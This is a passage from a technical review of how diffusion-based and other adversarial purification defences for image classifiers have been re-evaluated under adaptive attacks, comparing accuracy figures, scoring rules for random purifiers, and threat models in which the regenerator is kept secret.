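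Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a different approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, and this shorter chain of steps fits in memory. They computed gradients through the shorter chain, then measured accuracy on the original purifier. They attacked with 200 steps of projected gradient descent, averaging each step over 20 random purifications, and tested 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255.

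DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84%. The guided purifier from 2022 fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and an older purifier called ADP fell from 66.91% to 33.48%.

DISCO, a feed-forward regenerator, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to zero. It had scored 85.33% in Chen and Lu's oblivious test on the same dataset at the same budget.

Guiding the denoising towards the input made almost no difference under BPDA, but it lowered accuracy under the stronger attack. The purifier's accuracy under that attack was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance based on pixel error, and 6.88% with guidance based on structural similarity. Clean accuracy rose in the same order, from 87.70% to 93.75%. Guidance apparently preserves the perturbation along with the image, as Nguyen and colleagues later argued.

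Adding a purifier could even make a classifier less robust against this attacker. One adversarially trained classifier scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier, and 52.97% when the purifier added twice as many steps of noise. Testing only the classifier would have missed this drop.

Lee and Kim recommend projected gradient descent over AutoAttack for these defences, because AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than projected gradient descent did. They say AutoAttack may be a poor choice for defences that behave randomly. Randomness does not explain why AutoAttack was also the weakest attack on DBMA, which has none.

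### Exact gradients and the problem of scoring

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) removed the need for an approximation. Its program saves the image after each denoising step, along with the random noise used, and recomputes one step at a time during the backward pass. Memory use stays constant however long the chain is, and the running time roughly doubles.

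Accuracy fell most for a purifier based on an energy model, which improves an image over 1,500 small random steps. Its reported accuracy under BPDA was 54.90%. A version retrained with smoother activations scored 49.80% under BPDA, but only 6.08% when the attack used exact gradients.

Exact gradients made less difference for DiffPure. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The groups used different test images and settings, so gaps of a few points mean little.

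| Attack on DiffPure | Tested by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the victim alone | Chen and Lu | 89.45 |
| BPDA | Lee and Kim | 81.45 |
| Projected gradient descent, adjoint method | Lee and Kim | 74.38 |
| AutoAttack, shortened chain | Lee and Kim | 63.60 |
| Projected gradient descent, shortened chain | Lee and Kim | 46.84 |
| Projected gradient descent, exact gradients, 50 purifications | Du and colleagues | 41.76 |

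The last two figures are only about five points apart, which suggests that this type of attack can't be made much stronger on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results are less settled. At 4/255 with a ResNet-50, Lee and Kim measured 38.71% using 20 attack steps, while Du and colleagues measured 22% using 50. The second figure comes from only 100 images, but the gap is too large for the small sample alone to explain.

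Du and colleagues also tested purifiers trained on unsuitable images. Accuracy under attack was 35.48% with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and 7.65% with one trained on photographs of food, although the food model's clean accuracy was still 82.75%. In Chen and Lu's oblivious test, DiffPure kept 77% of its protection when trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. The tests are not equivalent, because food photographs are further from CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is, but an oblivious attack may well hide most of the loss of protection caused by unsuitable training images.

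Random purifiers raise another problem, because the same attacked image can get the right label on one attempt and the wrong one on the next. Let p be the probability that a single purification leads to the correct label. A tester can score the image in three ways:

- one purification: correct with probability p
- a majority vote over many purifications: almost always correct if p is well above 1/2
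- N purifications that must all succeed: correct with probability pᴺ

With p = 0.9 and N = 10, these three rules give 90%, almost 100% and 35%. Du and colleagues use something close to the second rule, averaging the classifier's scores over 50 purifications. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing with a single purification understates the risk from attackers who submit an image repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of several purifications fails, and report robust accuracy below 17.19%.

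The appropriate rule depends on the service. A login system may block someone after ten failures, while a spammer can keep resubmitting. But the strictest rule also penalises ordinary mistakes. If p is 0.97 on a clean image, ten purifications all succeed only 74% of the time, so a fair report gives clean accuracy under the same rule. The choice of rule can also make an attack look stronger than it is. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, reportedly cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but when Du and colleagues ran it and scored the resulting images over 50 purifications, accuracy was 61.57%.

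Kassis and colleagues also propose a majority vote as a better way to use a purifier, and then an attack that defeats it. Their perturbations change neighbouring pixels together, which produces smooth patterns instead of fine speckle, and reduce accuracy to about zero. *TARO* (2026), which introduces a new purifier, confirms this for two standard diffusion defences, which both scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack uses a learned measure of visual similarity to limit how different the image looks, but sets no limit per pixel, so these scores are not comparable with results at 8/255. They do show that a purifier that resists one kind of small change can have no defence against another.

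Much of the protection that remains seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that diffusion purifiers make effective attack directions hard to find but cannot remove adversarial perturbations. The results in *FlowPure* (2025), which uses a related type of generative model, also suggest this, since its deterministic versions did worst under adaptive attack. No purifier in that comparison scored above 43% on CIFAR-10 or reached 17% on CIFAR-100 against the stronger of its two adaptive attacks. *FlowPure* concludes that none is practical against an attacker with full gradient access.

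### How to judge a robustness claim

These re-evaluations suggest what to look for when a defence reports high robust accuracy:

- The tester took gradients through the regenerator and the victim together. If the input also guides the denoising, the gradients include that path. Kassis and colleagues found that earlier implementations had left it out.
- The tester checked the gradient code. Small errors matter here, such as rounding that makes the forward and backward passes use slightly different noise levels. Du and colleagues compared their gradients with exact ones and found agreement to about one part in a million.
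- If the regenerator is random, the attack averaged over several random runs at every step. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, using five runs instead of one raised an attack's success against DiffPure from 49.0% to 63.6%, and ten runs raised it to 67.4%.
- The attack ran until accuracy stopped falling.
- The tester tried several kinds of attack, including one that produces smooth patterns and one that uses only queries. If a query attack beats the gradient attack, the gradients are probably faulty.
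- Accuracy falls to about zero when the budget is very large. If it does not, the attack is likely to be broken.
- The report gives the scoring rule, the number of test images and the clean accuracy under the same rule.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust, as *Keep It Real* (2025) illustrates. Its first attack on a diffusion purifier, which used a U-Net, left accuracy at 69%, higher than before the attack, so the gradients were useless. A second attack reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 steps, but needed two data-centre graphics cards for two days. The purifier in that test used only nine diffusion steps.

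### Whether it helps to keep the regenerator secret

A defender may reply that outsiders do not have the regenerator's weights. The test should then measure how well an attacker can do with a different regenerator.

Lee and Kim tested a mild version of this by computing the attack with one common procedure for running a diffusion model's denoising steps and defending with another. The two procedures were DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which does not have to. The mismatch raised accuracy by only 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, but both procedures used the same trained network, so the attacker was missing only a small part of the defence.

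*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, tested an attacker who had the weights of the victim, always the same undefended ResNet-50, but did not know which purifier stood in front of it and could not query the pipeline. The attacker instead computed perturbations through a stand-in purifier, mainly a diffusion purifier that took only three denoising steps. The attack used 40 steps of projected gradient descent, averaged over five purifications, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table gives the share of 500 ImageNet-style pictures on which the attack succeeded.

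| Purifier in front of the victim | Oblivious attack | Attack through the diffusion stand-in | Attack through a mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 87.6 | 51.4 |
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 82.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 | 44.4 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
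| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

The overall average of 80.4% for the diffusion stand-in includes the undefended classifier in the first row. Over the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for the oblivious attack. Keeping the purifier secret gave these defences very little protection once the attacker had prepared for a purifier, even the wrong one.

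The mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its surroundings, was a poor substitute for most diffusion purifiers. Against DiffPure, using it raised the attack's success rate only from 6.0% to 7.4%. A perturbation that survives a weak filter may still contain fine detail that a stronger purifier removes. One that survives a strong purifier usually also survives a weak filter. A tester who simulates an attacker with an overly simple regenerator will therefore overestimate how much keeping the real regenerator secret helps.

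To check whether the perturbations were simply damaging the images, the study ran a second test at 16/255 in which the attacker had to make the victim output a specific wrong label, which general damage rarely does. The attack through the diffusion stand-in succeeded on 66.0% of images protected by DiffPure, and the oblivious attack succeeded on none.

These results depend on the attacker having the exact classifier. A company that keeps its regenerator secret usually keeps its classifier secret too, and the study did not test an attacker who lacked both. Its tests on undefended classifiers suggest that such an attacker could succeed much less often. Perturbations computed on the ResNet-50 with plain projected gradient descent fooled three other architectures only 2.8% of the time at 4/255, and the best specialised transfer attack fooled them 14.3% of the time.

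Perturbations computed through a purifier might transfer better between classifiers than those figures suggest. At 16/255, an attack computed on an adversarially trained transformer fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, while the same attack computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled them 6.2% of the time. Adversarial training forces an attack to change the parts of the picture that matter to many models, and a purifier might have a similar effect. Testing this would require changing the classifier while keeping the purifier, and then changing both. The study also did not include a feed-forward regenerator of the kind used by Liao and colleagues or DBMA.

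*TARO* reports a counterexample for purifiers. Smooth perturbations made against a version of DiffPure did not defeat TARO's purifier, even though both used the same diffusion model. This suggests that the purification procedure can matter as well as the network. The result comes from the defence's own developers, and the independent re-evaluations above are a reason to wait for someone else to test it.

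Borkar, Heide and Karam (2020) also found little transfer in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, where universal perturbations made on one defended network did not carry over to another. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, so it has to exploit a weakness that appears across the whole dataset. Their defence also repairs features inside the classifier instead of rebuilding the image beforehand. Their transfer test changed the classifier along with its defence, while the 2026 study held the classifier fixed. Any of these differences could account for the lack of transfer, so the two findings are compatible. Neither finding shows what happens when an attacker computes a separate perturbation for each image without knowing the regenerator or the classifier.

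### Where DBMA's attacker fits

DBMA's tests come closer to that situation, but their attacker can query the finished pipeline. The next table shows what each attacker can compute gradients through.

| Gradients through | What the attacker needs | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| The victim alone | Victim's weights | Liao and colleagues, Chen and Lu |
| Another regenerator, then the victim | Victim's weights | *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* |
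| A copy trained on the pipeline's answers | Queries to the pipeline | Nayak and colleagues |
| The real regenerator and victim | All weights | Lee and Kim, Li and colleagues, Du and colleagues |

The third attacker adapts to the regenerator without seeing it, so this test can distinguish a defence that has reduced its weaknesses from one that only hides its gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) explains that a model with hidden gradients often remains vulnerable to perturbations that fool a smoother version of it. A trained copy can provide that smoother version. In one of the paper's experiments, perturbations made on a copy fooled a classifier trained on small perturbations up to 71.25% of the time, but the attack stopped working when the classifier had trained on perturbations twice as large.

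In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), Mahmood and colleagues also use copies to test defences they did not design. They train a copy on images labelled by the defended system and compute the attack on that copy. Some of the defences can refuse to classify an image, as MagNet's detectors do. For these, a copy trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, needs an eleventh for refused images, and the attacker has to avoid perturbations that lead to a refusal. They leave open whether learning from refusals makes the attack stronger.

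Attacking a copy is still an indirect test of the defence, so DBMA's published figures partly measure how good the attacker's copies were. No test of DBMA computed gradients through the real wavelet filter, regenerator and victim model.

Such a test would take little compute, because the pipeline runs once per image and involves no randomness, so it needs no long denoising chains or averaging. Nayak and colleagues treat the victim model as a black box, but a tester can train their own, since it is an AlexNet on a public dataset, and read its weights. Only the filter is difficult to handle, because a small change to the image can alter which coefficients it keeps. A tester could hold that selection fixed while computing each gradient and update it before the next step. DBMA would probably score very low, since DISCO also rebuilds the image in a single deterministic pass and its score fell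 to zero.

A test with partial knowledge would be more relevant to the attackers DBMA is meant to stop. DBMA's code is public, so an outsider could use it to train a separate regenerator. If the victim is a commercial service that anyone can query directly, the outsider could also steal a copy of the undefended victim, place the new regenerator in front of it, and compute perturbations through both. This attacker would not need to query the defended pipeline, so limits on queries to it would offer no protection. Comparing this attack's success rate with that of the attack through a stolen pipeline would show how much DBMA's protection depends on keeping the trained regenerator private.
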